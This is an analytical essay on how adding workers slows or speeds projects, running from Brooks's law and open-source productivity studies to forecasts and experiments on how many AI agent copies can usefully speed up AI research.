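Brooks (1975), in *The Mythical Man-Month*, based the law on his experience managing OS/360, the operating system for IBM's System/360 computers. The project took about 5,000 years of labour between 1963 and 1966, and more than 1,000 people worked on it at its peak. It was late, used more memory than planned and cost several times the estimate.

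One decision about OS/360 shows how little extra people can add. Ten architects could have written its specifications in ten months, three months longer than the schedule allowed. The manager of 150 programmers, whose team would otherwise have had to wait, promised that they could do it on time, and Brooks gave them the job. With fifteen times as many people, they still finished three months late, and their work was much worse. Brooks estimated that the muddled design added a year to debugging. This isn't a clean test of team size, since the architects may simply have been better at writing specifications.

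### Why a late project gets later

Twice as many people can pick a field of cotton in half the time, because they can work side by side without talking. Brooks thought software was different for three reasons. Newcomers need training, which takes up the time of people who already know the project. Some work, such as debugging, can't be divided because one step often depends on the last. People who work on connected parts also have to communicate.

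Fred Brooks gives the example of three people who have four months to do a job that should take twelve person-months (one person-month is one person's work for a month). The first quarter of the job takes them two months instead of one. They have two months left to do nine person-months of work, so their manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, which leaves only two people doing the job. At the end of that month, seven person-months of work remain.

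Brooks concludes that the project finishes just as late as it would have without the newcomers. His figures for training alone don't support this:

| What happens after the second month | Finishing time |
|---|---|
| Nobody joins | 5 months |
| Two people join and need a month of training | 4.4 months |
| They also cause three person-months of extra work | 5 months |

The extra work comes from redividing the job into five parts, which wastes some of what the team has already done, and from longer testing at the end. Brooks mentions both sources of extra work but doesn't quantify them. Together they would have to take three person-months to cancel the benefit of the newcomers, and more than three to make the project finish later than it would have without them.

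Brooks's law is about late projects, where newcomers have little time to make up for the time spent training them. Brooks admitted that he was "oversimplifying outrageously", and he didn't think large teams were useless. He calculated that ten excellent programmers would need ten years to build OS/360, even if each was seven times as productive as a mediocre one and the reduced communication in a small team made them another seven times as productive. AI research has no single delivery date, so a company that adds workers has much longer to benefit from them.

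### Counting the pairs

Communication is the cost that grows fastest. If everyone in a team of n people has to coordinate with everyone else, the number of pairs is

n(n − 1) / 2

Ten people form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, which is 110 times as many. Suppose each pair talks for 15 minutes a week. Each person then spends a little over two hours of a 40-hour week talking in a team of ten, and nearly 25 hours in a team of a hundred. Total output peaks at about 80 members, and each person added after that reduces it.

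Few organisations work like this, because a hierarchy needs far fewer links. If each person deals only with their manager, a hundred people need 99 links instead of 4,950. Brooks favoured Harlan Mills's proposal to organise programmers like surgical teams, in which one person designs and writes the program and up to nine others support them. On a 200-person project, only the 20 lead programmers then need to coordinate, which makes 190 pairs instead of 19,900.

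Modular design also reduces the need to talk. If the parts of a system have agreed interfaces, the people who build one part don't need to know how the others work inside. But someone has to choose the parts and interfaces first. Brooks wanted a few architects to do this, because he thought a good design had to come from one mind or a few that agreed closely.

### What happened in real projects

Barry Boehm, who directed software research at the aerospace company TRW, developed the Constructive Cost Model (COCOMO) in the late 1970s. He based it on 63 TRW projects with 2,000 to 100,000 lines of code. The basic version estimates the labour a project needs from its size:

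labour = a × size^b

Labour grows in proportion to project size raised to the power b, which is 1.05 for small teams doing familiar work and 1.20 for projects with tight technical constraints. A project ten times as large therefore takes 11 to 16 times as much labour.

COCOMO also estimates how long a project lasts, which is proportional to labour^c, where c is 0.38 for the familiar projects and 0.32 for the constrained ones. The average size of the team is its labour divided by this time. Combining the two formulas gives the parallel exponent for lines of code per month:

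λ = (1/b − c) / (1 − c)

This is 0.92 for the familiar projects and 0.75 for the constrained ones. The penalty is mild, but the model compares large teams on large projects with small teams on small ones. Like Gustafson's result for computers, it doesn't show how much faster the same project would go with more workers. Not all studies find that large projects are less efficient. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes an analysis that found this only for projects in the programming language PL/I, while larger projects in Java and Visual Basic were more efficient.

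Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help write, provide much more data. Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (*How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, 2014) studied 164 of them, with 5 to 1,678 contributors each. They counted the active developers and their commits (sets of changes submitted to the shared code) in each five-day period. On average, commits rose with the number of developers to the power 4/3, so twice as many developers made about 2.5 times as many commits.

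That would mean a λ above 1 and no penalty. However, the effect was mostly limited to projects with up to 30 to 40 developers, and the sample favours successful projects, as the authors acknowledge. Volunteers may also turn up when there is a lot to do, such as just before a release. Busy weeks would then have more developers and more commits from each, even if the developers didn't make one another more productive.

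Sornette and colleagues offer two explanations for the pattern. One person's commit may prompt others, for example by revealing a bug. Alternatively, contributions may be so unequal that a larger group is more likely to include someone who does an enormous amount. Copies of one model would gain little from the second effect, because no copy would be much more productive than the others.

In 2016 Ingo Scholtes and two co-authors reported the opposite result for 58 popular projects with more than 30,000 developers in total. According to the summary in Maillart and Sornette's critical reply, *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016), output per active developer scaled as team size to the power −0.24 for commits and −0.36 for the number of characters changed. If everyone in a team is active, this implies a λ for total output of 0.76 or 0.64, respectively.

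The drop was much steeper, with exponents of −0.75 and −0.86, when Scholtes and his co-authors counted everyone who had contributed in the past 295 days. Large projects attract many occasional contributors, so those figures are less relevant to AI agents, which can work all the time.

The 2016 study also found that output per person fell fastest in projects where growth most increased the number of colleagues whose code each developer had to build on. *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019) cites this as evidence that coordination is one cause of the decline.

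### Why the studies disagree

Maillart and Sornette object that Scholtes and his co-authors chose only projects with more than 50 developers. They conclude that output per person rises with team size up to 30 to 50 people working at once, and may fall in larger projects. The two groups therefore nearly agree about projects on the scale of an AI company with thousands of agents.

The two sides also disagree about counting commits. Scholtes and his co-authors argue that commits must rise at least in proportion to the number of active developers, because a developer must make at least one commit to count as active. Maillart and Sornette reply with an example in which the busiest developer makes 10 commits and the nth busiest makes 10/√n. Five people then make 32 commits, but 25 people make only 86. This disproves the general claim, but the pattern can't continue past the hundredth person, who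 makes exactly one commit, because everyone after that must also make at least one. Commit counts can therefore still understate the penalty in large teams.

In *Big Data = Big Insights?*, Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) tried to explain the conflict with a more balanced sample. Among the projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that met their basic requirements, 59% had only two to four members, so a random sample would contain very few large teams. They instead took similar numbers of projects from most size ranges, 201 in total, with teams of 2 to 1,711 members. They measured output in eight ways, from commits to changes in the code's complexity.

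Output per person fell with team size on every measure. Doubling the team reduced it by 13% to 21%, or by 22% to 30% after Gote and colleagues adjusted for how people worked together, including the number of colleagues whose code each person edited. In small teams, this number rises as the team grows, and people who edit more colleagues' code also produce more. Studies of mostly small teams can therefore find that output per person rises with team size, even if it falls among teams that collaborate to the same degree.

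The unadjusted figures are a safer guide to what happens when a team grows. Someone who changes a lot of code will usually edit code written by more people, so the adjustment may partly treat a result of high output as a cause. The paper also isn't a neutral assessment of the dispute, because all three researchers who wrote the 2016 study helped write it.

| Study | Data | Measure of output | Implied λ |
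|---|---|---|---|
| COCOMO | 63 projects at TRW | Lines of code per month | 0.75 to 0.92 |
| Sornette and colleagues | 164 open-source projects, mostly small | Commits in five days | 1.33 |
| Scholtes and co-authors | 58 large open-source projects | Commits or characters changed in a week | 0.76 or 0.64 |
| Gote and colleagues, unadjusted | 201 open-source projects of all sizes | Eight measures over 42 weeks | 0.66 to 0.80 |
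| Gote and colleagues, adjusted | The same | The same | 0.48 to 0.64 |

All of these studies measure the amount of code or the number of changes, not their value. If two people solve the same problem separately, both solutions count as output, so the studies could understate the penalty. They could also overstate it, because large teams tend to work on large, complicated systems where any change takes longer. In the unadjusted results from Gote and colleagues, team size explains only 2% to 11% of the variation in output per person.

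### What changes when the workers are copies

Copies avoid most of the training because, as Trammell noted, they can start with identical knowledge and share logs. If the two newcomers in Brooks's example needed no training, the project would finish after 3.8 months, ahead of its deadline. Redividing the job would then have to take six person-months to cancel the benefit of adding them, compared with three if they needed training.

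Companies also have to hire people slowly. V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Laboratories estimated that a large project can sustain staff growth of 30% a year, according to O'Reilly's *Notes and References*, from a later edition of Brooks's book. Faster growth strains the informal relationships through which people share information. At 30% a year, a project would take 13 years to reach 30 times its original staff, while an AI company could add that many copies as soon as it had the chips.

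Briefing a copy still takes up working memory, so fewer copies fit on each chip. Copies might share one stored version of a common briefing, but each needs its own memory for what it reads and writes afterwards.

Work that can't be divided limits AI copies as much as it limits people. Brooks recommended scheduling a third of a project for planning, a sixth for coding and half for testing. On that schedule, instant coding alone would speed up the project by a factor of 1.2. AI agents can also plan and test, but when one bug hides another, the second can't be found until the first is fixed, so faster agents help and additional agents don't.

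AI copies can communicate more easily than human programmers, because an agent can pass on a full record of its work without a meeting and another can read it quickly. But the amount each agent has to read grows with the number of agents. Suppose each agent writes a 500-token report every hour and reads everyone else's. With ten agents, each would read 4,500 tokens an hour. With a hundred, each would read 49,500, more than twice the 20,000 tokens that Dean assumes a copy keeps in working memory on average. With 50,000, each would read about 25 million.

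A hierarchy can reduce this reading, but only by discarding detail. If one agent in every group of ten condenses the group's reports into one 500-token report, and other agents condense those reports in the same way, five rounds turn 50,000 reports into one. The final report summarises 25 million tokens in 500. An agent at the bottom might never learn that an agent in a distant group has already run the same experiment.

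Agents also have to combine their changes. If 100 agents each edit one of 1,000 files at random, about five pairs will choose the same file. With 1,000 agents, about 500 pairs will, a hundred times as many. A manager can prevent most of these clashes by assigning files, but then has to find a good way to divide the work beforehand. Changes to different files can also conflict, for instance when one agent alters a function that another relies on.

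Kokotajlo and Lifland count the similarity of copies as a loss for research, but it may make a coherent system easier to build. Brooks wanted a design to come from minds that agree, and copies of one model are likely to agree more than a random group of programmers would. Copies can still make incompatible choices if they have seen different parts of the project.

People tend to contribute less individually as their group grows, which psychologists call the Ringelmann effect. Maillart and Sornette list free-riding, which is not a coordination problem, as one of its two accepted causes. AI agents may not free-ride, in which case data on people would overstate the penalty for adding AI copies.

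Research also differs from building an operating system like OS/360, whose parts must all work together. Many experiments can stand alone, so agents testing separate ideas mainly need to avoid duplicating work and to combine the ideas that succeed. OS/360 is therefore a poor guide to early exploration, but a better guide to work on a large training system that many agents change at once.

### How large a penalty does this support?

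Under AI 2027's power law for computing power, progress is proportional to labour raised to the power 0.6 when the number of chips is fixed. If extra copies got in each other's way as much as programmers do in the unadjusted results from Gote and colleagues, having 30 times as many copies would speed up progress by a factor of 4 to 5, compared with 3 in the forecast. The adjusted results give a factor of 2.7 to 3.7. All these figures are within the forecast's interval of 1.5 to 6.

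The data on human programmers therefore give no reason to reject the factor of 3, but they can't confirm it. The largest team in these studies had 1,711 people, while AI 2027 describes 50,000 agents, and the studies disagree even about teams of 20. AI copies should lose less productivity than people to training and free-riding, but at that scale they could lose more to dividing work and combining changes. The human data make some penalty very likely for a workforce this large, but they can't show whether it would be smaller or larger than the penalty for human programmers, which depends on how well AI agents coordinate in practice.

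## How steep is the penalty in other models, and is there a ceiling?

Economists call crowding in research the stepping-on-toes effect, because people who look for ideas at the same time may find the same one. Most models of AI speeding up AI research are also based on the economists' rule, N^λ, so their values of λ can be compared with the 0.32 that AI 2027 implies.

### Why history doesn't reveal the exponent

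In Paul Romer's 1990 model of economic growth, the growth rate is proportional to the amount of research. As Trammell explains in *Second wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that this doesn't fit the historical record. The number of American scientists and engineers doing research had grown more than fivefold, but the economy was growing no faster. Jones proposed a model with both exponents from the technology equation described earlier, λ for crowding and β for ideas that get harder to find. Trammell lists several later studies of AI and growth that use models of this type.

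Either exponent can explain why five times the researchers didn't bring five times the growth. If the number of researchers rises at a steady rate, technology in Jones's model eventually grows at

growth rate of technology = (λ / β) × growth rate of researchers

Economists can estimate only the ratio of λ to β from the growth rates of research effort and technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a figure of 4% a year for the growth of research effort between 1930 and 2015. At that rate, technology should have grown by 1.29% a year with no crowding (a λ of 1) and a β of 3.1, or by 1.25% a year with a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4. Economists could not tell these two pairs apart using a century of economic data. But if the number of researchers suddenly rose 30-fold, progress would be 30 times as fast with the first pair and only 13 times as fast with the second.

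A sudden jump in the research workforce would let researchers estimate the exponents separately, because the remaining ideas would be as hard to find as before. Research workforces have rarely changed so abruptly.

Data on AI research have the same problem and some of their own. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* points out that counts of published papers miss ideas from other fields, while counts of a company's own staff and chips miss research done elsewhere. Measures of output often rest on the assumption that software has improved at a constant rate, which would hide any acceleration.

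### A value of 0.6, before computing power

Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff applied this kind of rule to AI research. He and Thomas Houlden built a simpler version for Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They consider an AI company that replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast.

Davidson and Houlden set λ at 0.6, so 30 times as many workers count as 7.7 times as much labour. They also assume that labour and computing power matter equally. With a fixed supply of chips, progress rises with the square root of labour, so the extra workers make it 2.8 times as fast. λ doesn't apply to thinking speed, so 30 times the speed makes progress √30, or 5.5, times as fast. Together the two changes make software progress 15 times as fast.

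Doubling the workers increases the pace of progress by 23% (a factor of 2^0.3). The exponent of 0.3 is λ (0.6) times the weight on labour (0.5). Davidson and Houlden give the exponent a range of 0.15 to 0.6, so 30 times as many workers would make progress between 1.7 and 7.7 times as fast.

They also considered other estimates, and their median for the speedup is 8, with a range of 2 to 32. The median is below 15 partly because weaker AIs will already have made the easier improvements by then. Several of the other estimates come from the same interviews and polls that Kokotajlo and Lifland used, so the median isn't an independent check on AI 2027.

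The rest of their model depends more on a quantity they call r, the number of times software doubles when the total research labour put into it doubles. Progress accelerates without extra chips if r is above 1. Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. Their adjustments, most of which are guesses, raise it to 4 to allow for better capabilities and for improvements made after the main training, then lower it to 1.2 because chips are fixed and software will be nearer its limits.

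Their r equals λ times the weight on labour, divided by β. It has the same weakness as the economists' ratio, because different values of λ and β can give the same r. With a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.25, r is 1.2, and 30 times as many workers would speed up progress by 2.8 times. With no crowding (a λ of 1) and a β of 0.42, r is still 1.2, but the same increase in workers would speed up progress by 5.5 times. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the evidence bears mainly on r, so they sample r separately from the exponent on workers.

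The exponent still affects how quickly progress accelerates. Suppose r is 2.5, and a doubling of software means an improvement worth as much as doubling the number of copies. The pace of progress then doubles after between five and six software doublings if the exponent is 0.3, about eleven if it is 0.15, and fewer than three if it is 0.6.

### A value of 0.5 for coders alone

In December 2025 the AI 2027 team replaced its forecasting models with a single larger one, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Coding labour and research taste are separate inputs, and the parallel exponent applies only to coding. The calculation has four steps:

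1. Add up the coding done by people and AIs across many kinds of task. One kind of task can replace another only slightly (ρ = −2), so a few tasks that AI does badly hold back the total.
2. Raise the total to the power λ, which is about 0.5. Four times as many coders therefore count as twice as much coding labour.
3. Combine this with computing power for experiments, using the CES formula with a ρ of about −0.155. Computing power has its own exponent of 0.65, so twice the chips count as about 1.6 times as much.
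4. Multiply the result by research taste.

The low exponents in the second and third steps make crowding fairly severe even when chips are plentiful. If a company doubled both its coders and its chips, research would go about 1.5 times as fast. (This figure and those below take the limit for unlimited coding labour as 15, the value Lifland recalled on AXRP, which implies a weight of 0.66 on computing power.)

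The steps also reduce the benefit of a smaller increase in coders. The team's median estimate for late 2025 was that AI helped a leading company as much as having 1.8 times as many software engineers. The square root of 1.8 is 1.34. After the third step, research goes 1.1 times as fast, which agrees with the speedup the team reported for that date.

By the same calculation, 30 times as many coders make research 1.7 times as fast. This result depends on the limit to the speedup from unlimited coding labour. The team's 90% interval for that limit runs from 2 to 201, which corresponds to speedups of 1.2 to 2.5 from 30 times as many coders.

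AI coders and human coders have the same exponent in this model. One of its authors has agreed that they should ideally have different ones, because AIs may coordinate better.

### What changed the team's mind about early speedups

The AI 2027 team also came to expect much less help from AI in the years before a superhuman coder. With median settings, its forecast for that milestone moved from January 2027 to December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides the five years roughly as follows:

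| Change in the model | Added delay |
|---|---|
| Less speedup from AIs that fall short of a superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Computing power for experiments treated as an input | 1 year |
| Slower growth in the company's chips and staff | 1 year |
| Other estimates, mainly of how quickly AI's coding ability grows | 1 year |

The two-year item has two causes. First, the old model left out how much harder software improvements get as researchers use up the easy ones, a mistake Lifland described to AXRP. Second, the team had assumed that an AI halfway to a superhuman coder would provide half the speedup on a logarithmic scale. If a superhuman coder makes research 5 times as fast, the halfway AI would make it 2.2 times as fast. The new model gives lower values for these intermediate AIs. Half of the difference came from a bug in the old calculation and half from an optimistic choice of method.

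None of the listed changes is a new estimate of crowding, so the longer forecast is not evidence that AI copies get in each other's way more than the team had assumed. However, treating computing power for experiments as an input is relevant to the broader penalty, because scarce computing power is one reason extra workers help less.

### METR's simpler version

Thomas Kwa thought the AI Futures Model was too complicated, and in February 2026 he reduced its 33 parameters to 8 in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. His formula is

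pace of research = (human labour / share of tasks not yet automated)^α × computing power^ζ

People work only on the tasks that AI can't do. If AI does 90% of the tasks, the same staff can put ten times as much effort into each remaining task, which multiplies effective labour by ten. The exponent α then reduces this gain.

Kwa puts α + ζ between 0.8 and 1, and labour's share of that total between 12% and 35%, so α is between 0.10 and 0.35. If computing power stayed the same, automating 99% of the tasks would raise labour 100-fold but speed up research by only 1.6 to 5 times. He describes the numbers behind his model as educated guesses, based on other forecasts and asking around.

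Labour's share has little effect on the date in Kwa's title, because he expects computing power to grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and contribute much of the progress. The share would matter much more in AI 2027, where the supply of chips stays roughly fixed and extra progress has to come from labour.

### Comparing like with like

The λ of 0.32 implied by AI 2027 comes from Kokotajlo and Lifland's factor of 3 for 30 times the workers, which already includes the shortage of computing power. The AI Futures Model team applied its λ of 0.5 to coding labour before allowing for that shortage, so the higher number doesn't necessarily mean a milder penalty.

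AI 2027's own power law for computing power lets us separate the effect of crowding from the effect of fixed chips. Under that law, progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.6 when chips are fixed, so a total exponent of 0.32 leaves an exponent of 0.32 / 0.6, or about 0.53, for crowding.

| Model | λ for crowding alone | Exponent with fixed computing power | Speedup from 30 times the workers |
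|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 3 |
| Forethought | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| AI Futures Model (coders only) | 0.5 | 0.16 | 1.7 |
| METR | Not separated | 0.10 to 0.35 | 1.4 to 3.3 |

The values for crowding are close together, at 0.5 to 0.6, and a little lower than most of the values for human programmers, although many people expect copies to coordinate better. But the agreement is weak evidence, because the models come from a small group of people who read and comment on one another's work. The AI Futures Model comes from the AI 2027 team, Kwa derived his model from it, and Davidson and Houlden thank Lifland for his feedback.

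The lower figure of 0.16 covers only coders, while AI 2027's factor of 3 is for workers who can also design experiments, interpret results and do theoretical research, so the two don't directly conflict. In the newer model, an AI that is good at those other tasks raises research taste instead, which has no parallel exponent.

### What a million times the workers would do

At 30 times the workforce, the choice of λ changes the speedup by a factor of four. The gap is far wider for the workforces that might follow, as these figures show for workers at normal speed:

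| Rule | 30 times the workers | 900 times | 1 million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.3 | 2.8 | 7.7 | 63 |
| λ = 0.5 | 5.5 | 30 | 1,000 |
| λ = 0.7 | 11 | 117 | 15,800 |
| AI Futures Model (coders only) | 1.7 | 2.7 | 5.2 |

With a million times the workers, a company would make a year's progress in 33 minutes if λ were 0.7, or in almost nine hours if λ were 0.5. Training a single large model takes longer than either.

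Some forecasts reach workforces of this size. Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by Greenblatt that a million-fold increase in effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) might give a company 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each thinking 4 times as fast. A company that started with 30,000 AIs would then have 30 million. No one has seen a research team close to that large, so the value of λ at that scale can only be extrapolated.

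### Trammell's ceiling

Trammell objected in July 2026 that in the standard models, research can go arbitrarily fast with enough workers. He thinks there is a limit to how many researchers can work productively at once, and that it depends on what he calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods for dividing work, doing it in parallel and combining the results.

His examples include a simulator accurate enough for engineers to test many changes to a factory at once, and Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate several AI agents so that one project can use more computing power.

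In his model, a company's effective research input is the smaller of two quantities:

effective research input = min(available research input, the amount its parallelization technology can use)

Suppose a company's tools can keep at most 100,000 agents doing useful work. Going from 50,000 agents to 100,000 doubles its effective input, and the usual rule then determines how much faster research goes. Increasing the number further, even to a million, adds nothing until the tools improve.

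The growth of a self-improving AI then depends on how quickly the tools improve as well. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

| How quickly parallelization technology improves | Result after AI automates research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research input grows | Same as in the standard models |
| Faster than technology in general, but slower than research input | Progress still explodes, but more slowly |
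| Only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth | Growth may be faster, but doesn't keep accelerating |

This matters for arguments such as Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which concludes that progress would probably accelerate because AI software has improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. In Trammell's model, fixed inputs still wouldn't produce an explosion if software had improved more slowly than research effort grew. But faster improvement isn't enough to show that they would, because human teams have probably been too small to reach the ceiling, in which case past data can't be used to estimate how fast the ceiling rises.

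### Why there might be a limit

Trammell's first reason is the chain of calculations within each training run, which extra chips can't shorten. Trammell shows that a company couldn't feasibly avoid this chain by using more chips to try every possible model at once and keep the best one. Even if each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models. Storing them all with present technology would take a cube whose side length in kilometres is a number with more than a trillion digits.

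His other reason concerns coordination. Copies may be much easier to coordinate than people, which could raise the ceiling a great deal at once. But raising it further is itself a research problem, and the number of researchers who can help with it is also limited.

These arguments make it very plausible that a ceiling exists, but they don't show that it is low enough to matter for AI 2027. In Trammell's example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. If doubling it normally takes ten years, doing so in ten minutes would be a speedup of more than 500,000. A ceiling could rule that out and still allow a speedup of 25. The standard rule doesn't predict that any real workforce could achieve a speedup of 500,000 either, since with a λ of 0.5 it would require about 280 billion times as many engineers.

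The objection also applies less to some models than to others. In the AI Futures Model, unlimited coding labour has a limited effect on the speed of research because ρ is below zero and chips are scarce. The limit comes from computing power, so if coders and chips both increased without end, the speed of research would too.

Kwa deliberately left even that limit out of METR's model. He reports that Lifland objected to such formulas because they imply that unlimited computing power would give unlimited progress even with constant labour. Kwa replied that developers with unlimited computing power might reach superintelligence in days or weeks, a speedup of 100 to 1,000 times. He added that the ratio of labour to computing power changes too little in his forecast for the difference to matter. The first reply seems closer to Trammell's view than to the formula, since a speedup of 1,000 times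 is still a limit.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published three months after Trammell's essay, also raises research effort to the power λ with no upper bound. In that model, the tasks that people still do cap the speedup, and the number of AIs that can work together doesn't affect the cap.

A less abrupt alternative is to let λ fall as the workforce grows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI researchers would divide up the most easily shared work first, leaving work that is increasingly hard to share. The benefit of each doubling would then shrink gradually. This seems more realistic than a fixed number of agents beyond which adding more doesn't help, since different parts of AI research would reach their limits at different times.

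### Ways around the ceiling

Trammell doesn't claim that his ceiling would prevent an intelligence explosion, or even necessarily delay one. He expects automated research to speed up innovation greatly, and he lists several benefits of AI that don't depend on the number of researchers:

- Each copy could become more intelligent, for example by developing better research taste.
- AI models presumably won't leave a leading company to found competitors, as human researchers do. In some economic models, this alone would speed up technology tremendously.
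- Developers could eventually make copies more varied than a human team of the same size. Copies are far more alike than people now, but Trammell thinks fine-tuning and continual learning (learning that goes on after a model is in use) should change that.

Better taste is the most important of these in the AI Futures Model. It predicts that coding will matter less and less after AI has automated research, since chips will be the bottleneck, and suggests that any software intelligence explosion would come mainly from AIs choosing and interpreting experiments better. At the start of the model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of a median one, and AI taste can rise far beyond that. A limit on the number of useful workers would do little to slow this kind of progress, but the time that experiments take would still slow it.

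Faster thinking also avoids much of the problem, because a fixed number of agents can plan, talk and write code more quickly. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's chain of estimates, the number of workers contributes only a factor of 3 to the total of 26. If the ceiling were as low as the company's human workforce, so that extra copies added nothing, the total would still be about 9. The loss would be much larger in forecasts that depend on the number of copies growing a thousandfold or more.

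Researchers might shorten long experiments too. In one version of Davidson and Houlden's model, the company uses some of its software improvements to make training quicker instead of making the next AI better. Every time the pace of progress doubles, training has to take half as long, which uses up one doubling of software. If the pace would otherwise double after five doublings of software, it now doubles after six. Davidson and Houlden found that this hardly changed their results.

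In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project began simulating the training run needed before a software improvement can take effect. This made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. The update lists no change to the parallel exponent. Brendan Halstead, who co-wrote it, also worried that the model was missing serial steps nobody had thought of, since it had left out retraining until recently. He therefore set a minimum takeoff length of six months in a quarter of his simulations.

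AI copies could coordinate better by communicating in ways that people can't. Current agents mostly exchange text, but Davidson and Houlden suggest that AIs might exchange long lists of numbers instead, and that copies might share their internal states directly. They guess that better coordination could make AI learn 3 to 10 times more efficiently. If this worked, it would be parallelization technology in Trammell's sense, and it might make the ceiling rise quickly.

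*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI automates tasks fast enough. This resembles Trammell's first case, in which the constraint loosens as quickly as research grows. But the finding doesn't answer Trammell, because automating a task doesn't ensure that more agents can usefully work on it at the same time.

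### How to look for the ceiling

Trammell proposes having progressively larger groups of agents work on NanoGPT for a fixed period. Every group would start with the same software and face the same remaining ideas, so differences between groups would reflect crowding and not the growing difficulty of the problem. Historical data makes these two effects hard to separate. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show whether the ceiling moves, which his three cases depend on. The researchers would also have to give each agent the same computing power in every group. Otherwise a large group might do badly only because it was short of chips.

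He also suggests studying past improvements to NanoGPT's training. If two improvements work equally well with or without each other, separate teams could have found them at the same time. If one is useful only after the other, they probably had to come in sequence, and more researchers wouldn't have produced them sooner. A long chain of dependent improvements would suggest a low ceiling. Because NanoGPT is tiny, though, both tests would reveal more about coordination than about delays from large training runs.

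## What do experiments with many AI agents at once show?

Several research groups have run experiments close to the one Trammell proposes, giving the same task to different numbers of AI agents. The results depend heavily on whether and how the agents work together. In the simplest design, each agent attempts the whole task alone and someone keeps the best result. In others, the agents divide the task or communicate while they work, and large teams often do both.

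### Repeated attempts

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of solving a problem. Ten independent agents all fail with probability 0.9^10, or 35%, so at least one succeeds 65% of the time. This helps only if someone can tell which answer is right, for example by running tests on a program or a proof checker on a formal proof. Without a check, picking one of the ten answers at random gives the same 10% chance of being right as using a single agent. Choosing the most common answer helps only if correct answers agree with each other more often than wrong ones do.

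If each attempt takes a day and agents keep trying until one succeeds, one agent needs ten days on average. Ten agents need about a day and a half, which is 6.5 times as fast and implies a λ of 0.81. A hundred agents almost always succeed on the first day, which is 10 times as fast. Adding more agents doesn't help, because no attempt takes less than a day.

Failures may not be independent, especially among copies of one model. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of solving each problem in one half of a set and no chance of solving the rest. Its average success rate is still 10%, but ten attempts solve only 45% of the problems, and no number of attempts can solve more than 50%. If copies always failed together, ten attempts would be no better than one.

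In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of repeated attempts on 12 tasks, from GPU programming to formal mathematics. A program scored every solution. They ran Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, about 100 times on each task, for 12 hours per run. The best of 20 agents achieved 60% to 94% of the gain from about 100 agents.

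They explain this with a simple statistical model. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is

μ + σ × a_N

where a_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. For large N, it is roughly √(2 ln N). Ten agents gain about 1.5 standard deviations over an average agent, a hundred gain 2.5, and ten thousand gain 3.9. A thousandfold increase in agents, from 10 to 10,000, therefore makes the gain only 2.5 times as large.

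The gain also depends on σ, how much scores vary from run to run. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, had high scores that varied little, so repeating its attempts added little.

One result seems to contradict the claim that extra speed is worth at least as much as extra workers. On a machine-learning task called Graph Node Classification, an agent averaged 52.0 points after 6 hours and only 52.7 after 12. Two agents that shared notes for 6 hours scored about 5 points more than a single agent. An agent twice as fast would do 12 hours of work in 6, so it would gain almost nothing if it carried on with its first approach. It could match the pair by alternating between two approaches, so extra speed is worth at least as much as extra workers only if the agent uses the added working time well.

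### Dividing a fixed budget

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams on six sets of tasks. They tested up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in 260 combinations of model, task and design. In some teams the agents never communicated, in others they debated as equals, and in others an orchestrator assigned the work. A fourth kind of team had both an orchestrator and direct contact between agents.

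| Task | Best team compared with one agent | Worst team compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web browsing | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing reported software problems | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

Averaged over all of these, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. Financial questions suited teams because one agent could follow regulatory news while others read company filings or assessed the effect on operations. In Minecraft, making a wall took three steps, each of which depended on the one before, and the teams created unnecessary jobs, such as checking an inventory that every agent could already see.

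In tests of larger teams, performance with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash peaked at seven agents and fell at nine. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, teams of equals peaked at a smaller size, and orchestrated teams gained little beyond five agents. Doubling a team's size also roughly tripled the total number of turns its agents took. Similarly, in a human team where everyone talks to everyone, the number of pairs grows faster than the number of people.

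The single agents and teams may not have had equal token budgets. Kim and colleagues say the budgets were equal, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. But they also report that single agents had five times as many successes per thousand tokens as the most complex teams, with almost the same success rate (46.6% versus 45.2%). Unless the budget and the successes per thousand tokens were calculated from different token counts, those teams must have used nearly five times as many tokens as single agents, and they still did no better on average.

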